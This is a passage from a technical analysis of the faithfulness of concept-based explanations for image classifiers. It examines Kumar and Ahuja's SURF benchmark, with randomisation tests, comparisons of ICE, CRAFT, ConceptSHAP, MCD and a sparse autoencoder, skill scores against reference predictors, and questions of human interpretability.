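Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two tests rank-non-equivalent if they can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They prove that this holds for three common tests of explanations that score or select parts of the input. In their view, the word "faithful" doesn't settle what the explanation is supposed to get right about the model, or which comparisons should count as evidence and how to turn them into one verdict, so a disagreement needn't mean that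 one of the tests is measuring badly. Whoever runs the test has to justify those choices by what the explanation is for. Here, someone who wants to know how confident the model is would prefer the second explanation, and someone who wants to account for the logit would prefer the first.

An explanation can look more faithful on a single image than it really is, though. For the embedding (1, 2), the second set of importances gives logits of 1.5, 4 and 0 where the model has 1, 2 and 1, and the EMD rises to 0.33. Averaging the EMD over many images reveals such errors.

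### Randomising the explanation step by step

Nobody has a set of explanations whose true faithfulness is known, so Kumar and Ahuja built three that they could confidently rank by faithfulness. They used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101 and gave each class one concept.

- In the perfect explanation, the directions and importances come from the final layer's own weights.
- In the second explanation, the directions stay correct, but each importance is a random number between 0 and 1.
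- In the third, the directions are random too. Kumar and Ahuja drew every entry from a normal distribution and scaled the result to length one.

They applied three surrogates to each explanation and added the layer's constants back at the end. ConceptSHAP's surrogate is a decoder, which they trained either to match the model's probabilities, using cross-entropy, or to minimise the absolute error in the logits. The results are averages over ten random seeds. True-class error is ICE's relative error on the logit of the correct class. Rank correlation compares the order of all the classes, with 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

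| Explanation | Surrogate | Top-1 | Rank correlation | True-class error | MAE | EMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | ConceptSHAP, cross-entropy | 9.0% | −0.02 | 1.27 | 1.97 | 0.865 |
| | ConceptSHAP, logit error | 6.1% | 0.08 | 2.15 | 0.54 | 0.883 |
| | ICE | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| | SURF | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | ConceptSHAP, cross-entropy | 9.0% | −0.02 | 1.27 | 1.97 | 0.865 |
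| | ConceptSHAP, logit error | 6.1% | 0.08 | 2.15 | 0.54 | 0.883 |
| | ICE | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| | SURF | 97.5% | 0.13 | 0.83 | 2.70 | 0.862 |
| All random | ConceptSHAP, cross-entropy | 97.6% | 0.02 | 181.7 | 168.2 | 0.125 |
| | ConceptSHAP, logit error | 6.1% | 0.08 | 3.59 | 1.72 | 0.883 |
| | ICE | 3.3% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.17 | 0.882 |
| | SURF | 1.3% | 0.00 | 1.01 | 3.17 | 0.883 |

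Only SURF gets worse at each step. As in the small example, ICE's surrogate doesn't use the importances, so it keeps its perfect score when they are random and fails only when the directions are random too. ConceptSHAP's decoder doesn't use the importances either, so its results for the first two explanations are identical.

The decoder trained with cross-entropy gives the strangest result. It agrees with the model on 9.0% of images when the concepts are perfect and on 97.6% when they are random. The EMD also improves, from 0.865 to 0.125, so the random explanation looks much more faithful on these two measures alone. But the average logit error rises from 1.97 to 168.

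The decoder trained on logit errors shows the reverse. On perfect concepts its MAE is only 0.54, but it picks the model's class 6% of the time and its EMD is no better than that of a fully random explanation. It probably returned nearly the same logits for every photograph. With 101 classes, most of a photograph's logits are for classes it doesn't belong to, and a decoder can get most of them roughly right without any information about the photograph. The true-class error of 2.15 is consistent with this, since the correct class's logit was off by more than twice its own size. These two failures are the best argument for reporting both distances, because either distance alone would have made one of the decoders look good.

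Top-1 agreement is a poor test of faithfulness even with SURF's own surrogate. It is still 97.5% with random importances, although the order of the other classes is almost entirely lost. This is probably because random importances between 0 and 1 never change the sign of a score. If the predicted class is usually the only one with a clearly positive score, it stays on top whatever the importances are.

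### Why the decoder failed on perfect concepts

Concepts that determine every logit exactly scored only 9% on ConceptSHAP's test, but much of that low score may come from how Kumar and Ahuja set up the decoder rather than from a flaw in the test. For each class, the decoder received only that class's concept scores. With one concept per class, it had to turn a single number into a 2,048-number embedding, from which the final layer then computed that class's logit.

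A perfect decoder exists even so. For the first two classes of the small example, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the decoder can turn any score u into the embedding (u, u). The first class's score of 2 becomes (2, 2), which gives the correct logit of 2, and the second class's score of 1 becomes (1, 1), which gives the correct logit of 1. The same method works for 101 classes in 2,048 dimensions as long as no class's weights are a linear combination of the others', because some vector then has a dot product of 1 with every class direction, and the decoder only has to multiply that vector by the score. A small network can easily represent this, so the decoder had enough capacity, but training failed to find the solution. Kumar and Ahuja started the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times its usual default, which may be part of the reason.

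In Kumar and Ahuja's earlier version, a similar network received the scores of all the classes at once, so it could compare them with one another, which a decoder that works from a single number can't do. The ResNet-50 in that version had no averaging step, so the input contained a number for every class at each of the 49 positions, close to 5,000 in all. Kumar and Ahuja also started from a learning rate of 0.005 and trained the network on the model's predicted class instead of its probabilities.

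The earlier set-up is closer to ConceptSHAP as Yeh and colleagues designed it, since their decoder also gets every concept's score at every position. The 9% figure is therefore a poor guide to the completeness score that perfect concepts would get with their method.

The jump to 97.6% is harder to explain. Photographs of one class tend to have similar embeddings, so they get similar scores on any direction, even a random one, and a decoder could learn which scores go with which class. That doesn't explain why the decoder failed to do the same with the perfect directions. The table gives averages without the spread between seeds, so it's also unclear how stable either result is. The experiments on bottleneck models with random directions independently support the general claim that a trained surrogate can make random concepts look faithful, so that claim doesn't depend on this row.

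The earlier version also shows that a surrogate can test the importances only if it takes them as given. Its network received scores already multiplied by the importances, so it formally met the second requirement. But the network was also trained, and if an importance is ten times too small, training can cancel the error by making the corresponding weight ten times larger.

### How hard the test was for SURF

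SURF's zero error on the perfect explanation follows from algebra. Its formula copies the final layer, and the perfect explanation consists of that layer's weights, so their outputs must match. Random importances make some error practically certain, because SURF multiplies by them. ICE's failure at the same step was just as predictable. Much of the experiment therefore restates Kumar and Ahuja's second requirement in numbers, and someone who doesn't accept the requirement has no reason to find the result persuasive.

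The order of the two randomised explanations was less certain in advance. SURF ranks them correctly, but the gap on probabilities is small (0.862 against 0.883).

The error with random importances is also large partly because the random values were too small. A true-class error of 0.83 means that the surrogate recovered only about 17% of the correct class's logit. Random numbers between 0 and 1 average 0.5, so the true importances must have been around 3. Setting every importance to 0.5 would have shrunk the logits about as much and given a similar MAE. The fall in rank correlation from 1.00 to 0.13 is better evidence that randomizing the relative sizes of the importances made the surrogate worse, since shrinking all the scores equally would have largely preserved their order. Shuffling the true importances among the classes would have been a cleaner test, because it would have kept their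 average size the same.

Kumar and Ahuja treat ICE's perfect score with random importances as a defect, but comparing it with SURF's score could also help someone repairing a method tell whether the importances or the directions are at fault. ICE's test in effect supplies the right importances for the directions, so a low ICE error with a high SURF error means that the importances are at fault, as in the second explanation. In the third, both tests give an MAE of 3.17, so the directions are at fault.

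A randomisation test can only show that a measure responds to damage. Shanklin and colleagues make the general point that knowing how reliably a test measures a requirement doesn't show that the requirement is the right one. Here the requirement is that a reader should be able to calculate all of the model's outputs by multiplying and adding, and the argument for it has to be based on how readers use explanations.

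### Does a short calculation make a simple explanation?

Kumar and Ahuja measure simplicity by counting learned parameters and arithmetic operations between the concept scores and the output. With K concepts for each of C classes, an embedding of D numbers and a decoder with H hidden units, they get these operation counts:

| Surrogate | Operations | In the experiment | Learned parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
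| SURF | 2KC | 200 | 0 |
| ICE | CD(2K + 1) | 614,000 | 0 |
| ConceptSHAP | 2C(HK + HD + D) | 205 million | 1 million |

The parameter count is informative because a surrogate with no learned parameters can't adapt to bad concepts. The operation count is less useful, since it depends on the implementation. ICE's 614,000 operations come from rebuilding the embedding and then applying the class weights. At the final layer, precomputing each w_i · v_ik gives the same logits with 2KC operations per image, the same number as SURF.

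A low count also does not mean that a person can follow the explanation. The perfect explanation has zero error and the lowest possible count, but its one concept per class tells a reader almost nothing. The count leaves out how the scores were computed, which for ICE and CRAFT involves a search for every image. Kumar and Ahuja can reasonably defend starting the count at the scores, since the reader sees the scores but never the rebuilt embedding.

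A calculation becomes harder for people to do when it has to cover every output. With five concepts per class, anyone can do the five multiplications for one class, but checking all 101 classes of Caltech-101 takes 505 concepts. The human studies in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023) put the upper limit for a practically useful explanation at 32 concepts or fewer. A reader would therefore look at one class, or compare two or three, while SURF-MAE weights all 101 equally.

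A more direct way to measure simplicity is to test whether someone can predict the model's output from the explanation. Studies with people are slow and hard to run at scale, so *ConSim* uses large language models instead of people and finds that they rank explanation methods consistently. By Kumar and Ahuja's count, a language model would be far too complex a surrogate, since it has many more parameters than ConceptSHAP's decoder. But its task is closer to a reader's, because it has to interpret the concepts as well as combine them. Counting parameters is a good safeguard against surrogates that learn to compensate for a bad explanation, but it reveals little about whether people can understand an explanation.

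### Comparing a surrogate with a guess

Kumar and Ahuja say that SURF gives an absolute measure of faithfulness, so that one can judge an explanation without comparing it with others. But although EMD runs from 0 to 1, an uninformative surrogate rarely scores 1. If a model gives two classes 60% and 40%, a guess of 50% each has an EMD of only 0.1. In the Caltech-101 experiment, a fully random explanation scored 0.883. Equal probabilities for all the classes would score about the same if the model gave its top class 89% on average. An EMD of 0.4 would therefore be much better than guessing for this network, but much worse than guessing for the two-class model.

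Forecasters deal with the same problem by dividing a forecast's error by the error of a simple reference forecast. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, applies this to surrogates. Let D(s) be the surrogate's average error against the model and D(r) the error of a reference predictor r on the same inputs. Then

skill = 1 − D(s) / D(r)

A skill of 1 means the surrogate matches the model exactly, 0 means it does no better than the reference, and a negative value means it does worse. Burger measures error as the squared difference in probability, but the formula works equally well with SURF's distances.

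In the small example, a reference that gives all three classes the same probability has an EMD of 0.37, so the explanation with an EMD of 0.15 has a skill of 0.60. For the logits, a reference of 0 for every class has an MAE of 1.33, and the skill is 0.31. If the reference is 1 for every class, its MAE is 1 and the skill drops to 0.08. The score has to be reported with its reference, because a weak reference will make almost any explanation look skilful.

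The randomisation results show how much the skill score depends on the reference. Against the fully random explanation, the explanation with correct directions and random importances has a skill of 0.15 on logits and 0.02 on probabilities. But the decoder that seemed to return the same logits for every photograph had an MAE of 0.54, and against a constant prediction about that good, the skill on logits would be about −4. Always guessing each class's typical logit, without using the explanation, would then give about one fifth of the error. Kumar and Ahuja report no constant predictor, so the 0.54 is only a stand-in, but a real one would be easy to compute.

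In his own experiment, which used neither images nor concepts, Burger trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. He then chose 50 points near the boundary between them and fitted a simple logistic model around each. The reference was a constant, the network's average probability over the points used for fitting. Average skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.258 close to the point being explained. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so the overall score hardly reflected the region the explanation was about.

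SURF's averages can likewise hide errors on the class being explained. Kumar and Ahuja balance their test set across the classes, so SURF evaluates concepts found in pictures of ferries almost entirely on pictures of other things. That is appropriate if the explanation is meant to cover why the network rejects "ferry" for a photograph of a chair. If it is only meant to explain why the network recognises ferries, the relevant images are the few photographs of ferries. Burger recommends reporting the error near the explained input separately from the overall error, which for concepts would mean separate scores for images inside and outside the class.

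## Seven methods compared on one linear test

In June 2026, Kumar and Ahuja published a benchmark at the computer vision conference CVPR that applies SURF to seven methods: CDISCO, ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP, MCD, HU-MCD and a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They conclude that many explanations that look convincing are not faithful. The errors are large, but how much they count against a method depends on what it was designed to explain. ICE, CRAFT, MCD and HU-MCD were all designed to explain one class at a time.

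### Tasks, networks and gaps

The benchmark has three tasks:

- Object classification uses a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, which gets 95.6% of test images right.
- Face attributes uses MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, which predicts yes-or-no attributes of the celebrities in CelebA with 91.6% accuracy. The methods treat each attribute as a separate classification problem.
- Age uses a vision transformer that estimates how old people in photographs are, with an average error of 5.1 years. There is only one output, so the methods look for concepts in all the photographs at once.

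Every method gets five concepts per output. On Caltech-101, the methods that work class by class learn each class's concepts from the training images that the model assigned to that class, correctly or not.

Three of the methods can't explain the transformer. ICE and CRAFT depend on NMF, which can't factorise the transformer's embeddings because they contain negative numbers. HU-MCD hides parts of an image with a technique made for convolutional networks. Kumar and Ahuja repeated the classification task on two convolutional networks, VGG11 and InceptionV3, but there are no HU-MCD results for either.

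They also had to write CDISCO's step for computing importances, which was missing from its published code, and guess whether it should use images of all classes or only of the class in question. For ConceptSHAP, they modified a third party's implementation in three places. Their version learns 100 shared concepts and keeps the five with the largest Shapley values for each class. Both methods have some of the worst scores in the benchmark, which may be partly due to these implementations.

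### Right class, wrong probabilities

On ResNet-50 the SAE had the lowest probability error, an EMD of 0.195, so on average about a fifth of the surrogate's probability was on the wrong classes. ICE ranked the same class first as the model on 98.9% of the images, but its EMD was 0.628. These are the results on the other two networks, where guessing would give a top-1 agreement of about 1%:

| Network | Method | Top-1 | EMD | MAE | Rank correlation |
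|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | SAE | 62.4% | 0.567 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| | ICE | 93.7% | 0.616 | 3.58 | 0.50 |
| | MCD | 83.3% | 0.738 | 1.95 | 0.31 |
| | CRAFT | 51.0% | 0.844 | 2.50 | 0.21 |
| | ConceptSHAP | 1.1% | 0.884 | 3.28 | 0.00 |
| | CDISCO | 0.4% | 0.936 | 2.89 | −0.01 |
| InceptionV3 | SAE | 72.0% | 0.226 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| | MCD | 89.1% | 0.327 | 2.76 | 0.39 |
| | ICE | 50.3% | 0.595 | 3.34 | −0.05 |
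| | CRAFT | 8.4% | 0.652 | 4.26 | 0.13 |
| | ConceptSHAP | 9.7% | 0.754 | 4.31 | −0.08 |
| | CDISCO | 1.5% | 0.847 | 4.08 | 0.01 |

The SAE has the lowest MAE and EMD on both networks, and Kumar and Ahuja call it the most faithful. But on VGG11, its top class differs from the model's on 38% of the images, compared with 6% for ICE. Someone who wants to know why VGG11 predicted "ferry" would have reason to prefer ICE, since an SAE explanation would often give another class the highest score.

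ICE's agreement drops from 94% on VGG11 to 50% on InceptionV3, and MCD's EMD drops from 0.738 to 0.327. A ranking of the methods on one network may therefore not hold on another.

### Why a random explanation is hard to beat on logits

On ResNet-50, four of the seven methods had a logit error at least as high as that of the fully random explanation in the randomisation test, which had an MAE of 3.17 on the same network. The random explanation's error is this low because its outputs are close to zero, so the comparison does not show that the four methods learned nothing.

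A random direction in 2,048 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any embedding, so the concept score is typically about 1/45 of the embedding's length. The random importance, which is below 1, shrinks it further. When a surrogate outputs roughly zero for every class, its error is the average size of the model's logits.

The randomisation results allow a rough estimate of those logits. The random explanation's EMD of 0.883 fits a model that gives its top class a probability of about 89% on average. With 101 classes, the top logit must then be about 6.7 above the others. The decoder that seemed to return the same logits for every photograph had an MAE of only 0.54, so most of the logits must be close to a common value. Its average error on the correct class was larger than that class's own logit, so the common value must be negative. A typical photograph probably has one logit near 3.6 and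 the other hundred near −3.1.

On a network like this, a surrogate can capture a good deal of information about a photograph and still have a larger error than an explanation that always outputs zero. For example, if the model gives a chair photograph a ferry logit of −3.1 and the surrogate gives it 1, the surrogate's error on that class is 4.1, compared with 3.1 for an output of zero.

CRAFT cannot win this comparison, however good its concepts are. NMF keeps its concept scores from being negative, and its Sobol indices are shares of variance, so they aren't negative either. Leaving aside the layer's constant, the sum for a class therefore can't fall below zero. If the model's logits are about −3.1 for 100 of the 101 classes, CRAFT's MAE must be at least about 3.1.

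The random explanation had one concept per class, while the methods had five. Using five random concepts would make the sums noisier by a factor of about √5, but the average error would hardly change because the noise is as likely to raise a logit as to lower it. The unequal number of concepts is a flaw in the comparison, but it probably didn't determine the result.

A stricter reference is a constant prediction, which gives each class its typical logit every time. The decoder's MAE of 0.54 can stand in for the error of that prediction. An MAE of 3 is very poor by comparison, and even the SAE's 0.47 on VGG11 may be no better than the constant prediction.

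### Concepts from one class, scored on all the others

Kumar and Ahuja offer two reasons for the large errors. First, most of the methods find concepts in images of one class, and SURF then applies them to images of every other class. Second, none of the methods requires its concepts to reproduce the logits. NMF, for instance, is optimized only to reconstruct the embeddings.

The first reason explains ICE's results well. Suppose ICE has found hull, water and funnel concepts for "ferry" and the photograph shows a chair. ICE approximates the chair's embedding with the closest non-negative mixture of these concepts, but the fit is poor and the scores are small. Evidence of other things, such as chair legs, presumably pushes the model's ferry logit down to −3.1. The sum ends up near zero because no concept found in pictures of ferries can represent that evidence.

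Suppose ICE gets the chair logit exactly right, at 3.6, but gives each of the hundred other classes 0 instead of −3.1. The chair's lead shrinks from 6.7 to 3.6, and softmax gives "chair" 27% instead of 89%. The EMD is then 0.62, close to ICE's measured 0.628, though the match could be a coincidence. The MAE would be about 3.07, close to that of a random explanation, even though the logit for the class being explained is exact. Overconfidence can't explain ICE's measured EMD. When the surrogate and the model agree on the top class, an overconfident surrogate can have an EMD of at most about 0.11 here, because the model gives the other classes only 11% of the probability.

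Zhang and colleagues trained each ICE explainer on images of a single class and measured the relative error only on that class's logit. For top-1 agreement, they considered only five candidate classes. They never claimed that ICE would approximate the other hundred logits accurately. It seems unfair to let those classes supply 99% of the error, since a reader who asks why the network predicted "chair" doesn't look up the concepts for "ferry".

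Close rivals do matter to that reader, though, as "ambulance" does for a picture of a police van. The concepts of one class alone also can't explain why the network was 89% sure, because a probability depends on every logit. A more reasonable criticism of SURF-MAE is that it weights "piano" as heavily as "ambulance", when a reader might ask only about the classes the model ranks near the top. Reporting the error over the model's five highest classes alongside the full MAE would show whether a method fails on close rivals or only on unlikely classes.

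Defenders of SURF can also argue that the restriction to one class is a fault in the methods. *FaCT* lists class-specific concepts among the restrictive assumptions that such methods make about what a model learns, and its own concepts are shared across classes. A network with a single embedding for all classes has no separate set of features for ferries. If its ferry logit depends on chair legs, an explanation without chair legs leaves out part of the computation.

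### Which importances ICE received

Kumar and Ahuja state in their appendix that ICE's importances came from TCAV. If this is literally true, ICE was at a serious disadvantage to MCD in the comparison. At the final layer, a TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, while an ICE explanation displays the dot product of the concept direction with the class weights. MCD's importances were exactly those dot products.

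However, Zhang and colleagues use the name TCAV for something else. They estimate a concept's importance as an average derivative:

importance = average over embeddings a of [f_i(a + εv) − f_i(a − εv)] / 2ε

For a linear layer with weights w, the difference in the brackets is 2ε (w · v), so the importance is w · v. ICE displays this weight in logit points, and it's the same for every image.

Results from the earlier version of the benchmark suggest that Kumar and Ahuja used this derivative. In that version they tested ICE and a plain NMF baseline whose importances were all set to 1. The average logit errors were 359 for ICE and 84 for NMF. Both methods have non-negative concept scores, so if ICE's importances had been 0 or 1, its totals would have fallen between zero and those of plain NMF, and they couldn't have been four times as far off. This assumes that both runs scaled the directions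 in the same way. The final appendix describes ICE's importances in the same words as before, so ICE probably received the right weights, and the class-specific concepts are a better explanation of its errors.

The linear test is arguably less fair to CRAFT and ConceptSHAP. ConceptSHAP's Shapley values are shares of a completeness score of at most 1, so with 100 concepts they average at most 0.01. Its sums will therefore be close to zero whatever its directions are. On VGG11, its top-1 agreement of 1.1% and rank correlation of 0.00 are at chance level.

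### How much is only a matter of scale

Rank correlation can separate some of these problems, because multiplying every importance by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the classes. An explanation whose only fault was a common error of scale would therefore have a rank correlation of 1. The highest value in the table is 0.77, for the SAE on InceptionV3, and most are below 0.5, so a common error of scale can't fully explain the results.

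But the rank correlation can be low even when the directions are good. The importances may be too large for one class and too small for another, and this alone can scramble the order. Perfect directions with random importances had a rank correlation of 0.13 in the randomisation test.

The network's training also makes the order fragile. Kumar and Ahuja used label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class somewhat below 100% and divides the rest equally among the other classes. At the common setting of 10%, each of the hundred wrong classes has a target of about 0.1%. Training therefore pushes all the wrong classes towards the same logit, and small differences decide which ranks fortieth and which sixtieth. A surrogate that is off by half a point can scramble that order without missing anything a reader would care about.

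Scale does have a large effect on ICE's probabilities. In the rough picture above, doubling all of ICE's importances would widen the top class's lead from 3.6 to 7.2 and raise its probability to 93%. The EMD would fall from 0.62 to about 0.04, but the MAE would still be about 3.1, because the hundred other classes would stay at zero. Multiplying the importances by one number, the same for all classes, might therefore greatly reduce ICE's EMD while barely changing its MAE. A benchmark could report the EMD before and after the best such rescaling, so that developers could see whether a method needs new concepts or just a different scale.

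### Five concepts per class or 505 for everyone

The SAE scores best partly because it works under different constraints. It learns 505 concepts, five for each of the 101 classes, and Kumar and Ahuja let five be active at a time. The class-specific methods also learn 505 concepts in total, but their explanations differ in size from the SAE's.

With class-specific concepts, each of the 101 classes has five importances, 505 in all. An SAE concept can have a positive or negative importance for any class, so 505 SAE concepts have up to 505 × 101 = 51,005 importances. Unlike ICE, the SAE can therefore have a concept for chair legs that is active in the photograph of a chair and has a negative importance for "ferry".

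To learn what the network looks for in ferries in general, you would read five rows of patches from ICE but might have to go through hundreds from the SAE. The SAE's explanation of a single photograph is shorter, though it may include more than five concepts. The SAE learned from embeddings before the network averages them over its grid, so if five concepts can be active at each of 49 positions, the whole photograph can have up to 245 active concepts.

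Like the SAE, ConceptSHAP shares its concepts across classes, and it still does badly, so sharing alone is not enough. But ConceptSHAP may use only five concepts for each class, and its importances have the wrong units, so comparing it with the SAE doesn't show how much sharing contributes. Rerunning SURF with only the SAE's five most important concepts for each class would be more informative.

"Five concepts" is also a loose description of MCD and HU-MCD, because each of their concepts is a subspace with several directions, and Kumar and Ahuja give every direction its own score and importance. On ImageNet, MCD's concepts had about 44 directions each. With five concepts of that size, the sum for a class would have more than 200 terms, compared with five for ICE. However, Kumar and Ahuja did set MCD's leftover part to zero; keeping it would have made MCD's error zero by construction.

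### Is any of the seven faithful?

None of the seven methods is faithful by the strictest standard, because every error is above zero. That standard isn't very useful, since the only explanation known to meet it is the classifier's own weights. But Kumar and Ahuja don't say how large an error is tolerable.

Burger's skill score shows the differences more clearly. With the random explanation's EMD of 0.883 as the reference, the SAE has a skill of 0.78 on ResNet-50 and ICE has 0.29. This reference is fair for the EMD because the test set contains the classes in equal numbers, so no constant guess could do much better than equal probabilities. By this measure the SAE removes most of the random explanation's error, and calling it unfaithful without qualification seems too harsh. The label is more deserved on VGG11, where the SAE has an EMD of 0.567 and 62% agreement.

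Kumar and Ahuja suggest that VGG11 and InceptionV3 have more nuanced probabilities, so the EMD can be large even when the logit error seems small. Another possible cause is that averaging over 101 classes hides large errors on the top class.

The verdict is correct if it means that a reader can't calculate the model's outputs from these explanations as published, but it doesn't show that the concepts are irrelevant to the network. The benchmark also doesn't test concepts from earlier layers, since SURF works only at the final layer.

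### More concepts

MCD finds its concepts in whole photographs and HU-MCD in separate pieces of them. HU-MCD had the lower error with few concepts, but MCD did better when Kumar and Ahuja used more. HU-MCD may do well at first because a cut-out piece gives a cleaner first concept. But the embeddings of cut-out pieces may also differ a little from those of whole photographs, which SURF uses to test the concepts. This mismatch could hold HU-MCD back once both methods have captured the obvious patterns.

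Adding concepts eventually reduces MCD's error, because with enough directions it reproduces the entire embedding and its importances are exact. A method with unsuitable importances has no such guarantee, because each extra concept adds another wrong number to the sum.

### Refitting the importances

In the earlier version of the benchmark, Kumar and Ahuja tested how much an explanation improves when they keep its directions fixed and optimise only the importances. They removed the averaging step from a ResNet-50, so the final layer had separate weights for each of the 49 grid positions, and gave every method 49 concepts per class. They chose the importances that minimised the MAE on the training images. In a second run, they also fitted how much each concept should count at each position. For the last row of the table, they optimised the concepts' directions as well.

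| Method | MAE as found | EMD as found | MAE refitted | EMD refitted | EMD with positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 106.8 | 0.120 | 0.979 | 0.534 | 0.203 |
| NMF | 83.7 | 0.933 | 0.813 | 0.303 | 0.097 |
| PCA | 15.3 | 0.879 | 0.719 | 0.216 | 0.055 |
| CDISCO | 3.31 | 0.985 | 1.529 | 0.968 | 0.886 |
| ICE | 359.0 | 0.977 | 0.814 | 0.308 | 0.121 |
| CRAFT | 4.26 | 0.799 | 0.780 | 0.420 | 0.203 |
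| ConceptSHAP | 2.04 | 0.870 | 0.805 | 0.631 | 0.426 |
| Optimised concepts | – | – | 0.498 | 0.123 | 0.023 |

PCA's EMD fell from 0.879 to 0.216, although its directions did not change. ICE and plain NMF, which factorise the embeddings in the same way, started with very different errors and ended with nearly the same one. Most of the methods evidently had better directions than their importances suggested. Kumar and Ahuja interpret the result the same way.

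Refitting brings back the problem that SURF was meant to avoid, because the fitted values can now compensate for a bad explanation. It fits about 5,000 importances plus a constant for each class, or roughly 240,000 numbers when it includes the positions. The experiment didn't include the obvious control, random directions with refitted importances. PCA's improvement would probably survive that comparison, since there would be only 49 random directions per class.

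K-means differs from the other methods. Before refitting, its logits had an MAE of more than 100, yet its EMD was only 0.120. Logits that large put almost all the probability on one class, and for K-means this was the class the network predicted 90% of the time. This earlier network was trained without label smoothing, so it probably also put most of its probability on one class, and K-means's overconfidence added very little to its EMD. Refitting cut its MAE to 0.979 but raised its EMD to 0.534.

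The same thing happened on an ordinary ResNet-50 with the averaging step and apparently one concept per class, and the effect was larger. With all importances set to 1, K-means agreed with the model on 98.0% of the images and had an EMD of 0.170. After refitting, its MAE fell from 2.86 to 0.67, but agreement dropped to 5.6% and the EMD rose to 0.838. Kumar and Ahuja take this as a sign that the concept doesn't line up with the class weights. The choice of target seems just as important. Like the decoder trained on logit errors, the optimiser can get most of the 101 logits nearly right without information about the photograph, here by shrinking the importances and relying on the constants.

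With one cluster per class, the K-means concept is the average embedding of the class. So the average concept that would beat ICE, FACE and LAD on their own tests also does well on SURF's EMD, but it is no more informative on this test than on the others.

### Concepts optimised for faithfulness

Optimising the directions along with the importances lowered the EMD from 0.216 for PCA to 0.123, and to 0.023 with positions. On a vision transformer with one concept per class, the error was zero to three decimal places because the optimiser had recovered the class weights.

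With several concepts, the optimiser has no reason to prefer meaningful ones. If a concept score is a dot product, as it was in this version, the predicted logit on a network that averages over positions is

ŷ_i = α_1 (h · v_1) + α_2 (h · v_2) + … = h · (α_1 v_1 + α_2 v_2 + …)

Only the sum in the last brackets affects the output. Any set of directions that adds up to the class weights is therefore perfectly faithful, whether it splits them into wheels and lettering or into two meaningless halves. Kumar and Ahuja leave open whether the gain in faithfulness makes the concepts less interpretable. The formula gives good reason to suspect that it does, unless the objective also rewards concepts people can recognise.

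### ICE in two versions of the benchmark

ICE's results on ResNet-50 changed enormously between the versions:

| Version | Averaging over positions | Concepts per class | Concept score | EMD | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | No | 49 | Dot product | 0.977 | 1.7% |
| Earlier | Yes | 1 | Dot product | 0.733 | 27.6% |
| Final | Yes | 5 | ICE's own search | 0.628 | 98.9% |

The final version also used a network trained with label smoothing and dropped the constant shift that had aligned the two sets of logits. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell exactly how much each contributed, but the concept score is the most likely cause of the jump in agreement.

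ICE computes its scores by finding the mixture of directions that best rebuilds the embedding, whereas dot products count the overlap between directions twice. For example, if the wheel direction is (1, 0), the lettering direction is (0.6, 0.8), the embedding is (5, 4) and the class weights are (1, 1), then the logit is 9 and the importances of the two directions are 1 and 1.4. ICE's scores are 2 and 5, and multiplying them by the importances gives 2 + 7 = 9, which matches the logit. The dot products are 5 and 6.2, which give 5 + 8.68 = 13.68. With 49 overlapping directions instead of two, the excess can be far larger, which is consistent with ICE's average error of 359.

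The earlier version named CRAFT and ConceptSHAP as the most faithful of the published methods. A reader who relied on it would have dismissed ICE because of a concept score that ICE doesn't use. The final version is fairer in this respect. Its remaining choices, such as how to convert a Sobol index into an importance, deserve the same scrutiny.

### Unfamiliar and altered photographs

An explanation that matches the model on ordinary photographs may fail on others. The earlier version tested this by keeping the refitted explanations from Caltech-101 and applying them to Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes. With positions included, PCA's EMD rose from 0.055 to 0.340, ICE's from 0.121 to 0.263, and that of the optimised concepts from 0.023 to 0.070. (PCA's results on these pictures are identical with and without positions, which looks like a copying error.)

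On Fashion-MNIST, however, the EMD fell for five of the eight sets of concepts when only the importances had been refitted. CDISCO's agreement with the model rose from 1% to 50%, although CDISCO itself hadn't changed. This is probably because the network assigns about half of these pictures to one class, so a surrogate that nearly always predicts that class can agree with it half the time. An EMD on unfamiliar images needs its own baseline before anyone compares it with the EMD on familiar ones.

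In the other test, Kumar and Ahuja looked for the worst case. They altered the pixels of 100 training photographs, by at most about 2% of the brightness range, to make the surrogate's output differ as much as possible from the model's. PCA's EMD rose from 0.038 to 0.627 and ICE's from 0.095 to 0.727. The optimised concepts still had the lowest EMD, but it rose from 0.009 to 0.388. In one face photograph, the model stayed nearly as confident as before, while the probability of "face" according to CRAFT's explanation fell to about 10%.

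Any explanation that does not match the model perfectly is open to this attack. Its combined weights differ from the model's in some direction, and the embeddings of ordinary photographs may hardly vary along it. An attacker only has to find pixels that move the embedding in that direction. The result rules out faithfulness on all possible images, the strongest of the three kinds that Ramaswamy and colleagues distinguish, but it gives little information about how often an explanation fails on unaltered photographs.

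## Whether concepts that look right help people predict the model

SURF assumes a reader who multiplies scores by importances without ever making a mistake. Real readers look at rows of patches and form an impression, and the only way to find out what they learn is to test them. Researchers have tested three different things:

- coherence, meaning whether people can see that a concept's patches belong together;
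- nameability, meaning whether different people give a concept the same name;
- predictive use, meaning whether people who have seen the concepts get better at guessing the model's answer for a new image.

Tests of coherence and nameability don't involve the model's output, so they measure interpretability alone. Tests of how well people predict the model do involve it, because a guess counts as right only if it matches the model's answer. But they give indirect evidence of faithfulness, since people may misread a faithful explanation and guess badly, or guess well from an unfaithful one that happens to get one important thing right.

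### Coherent patches that the model barely uses

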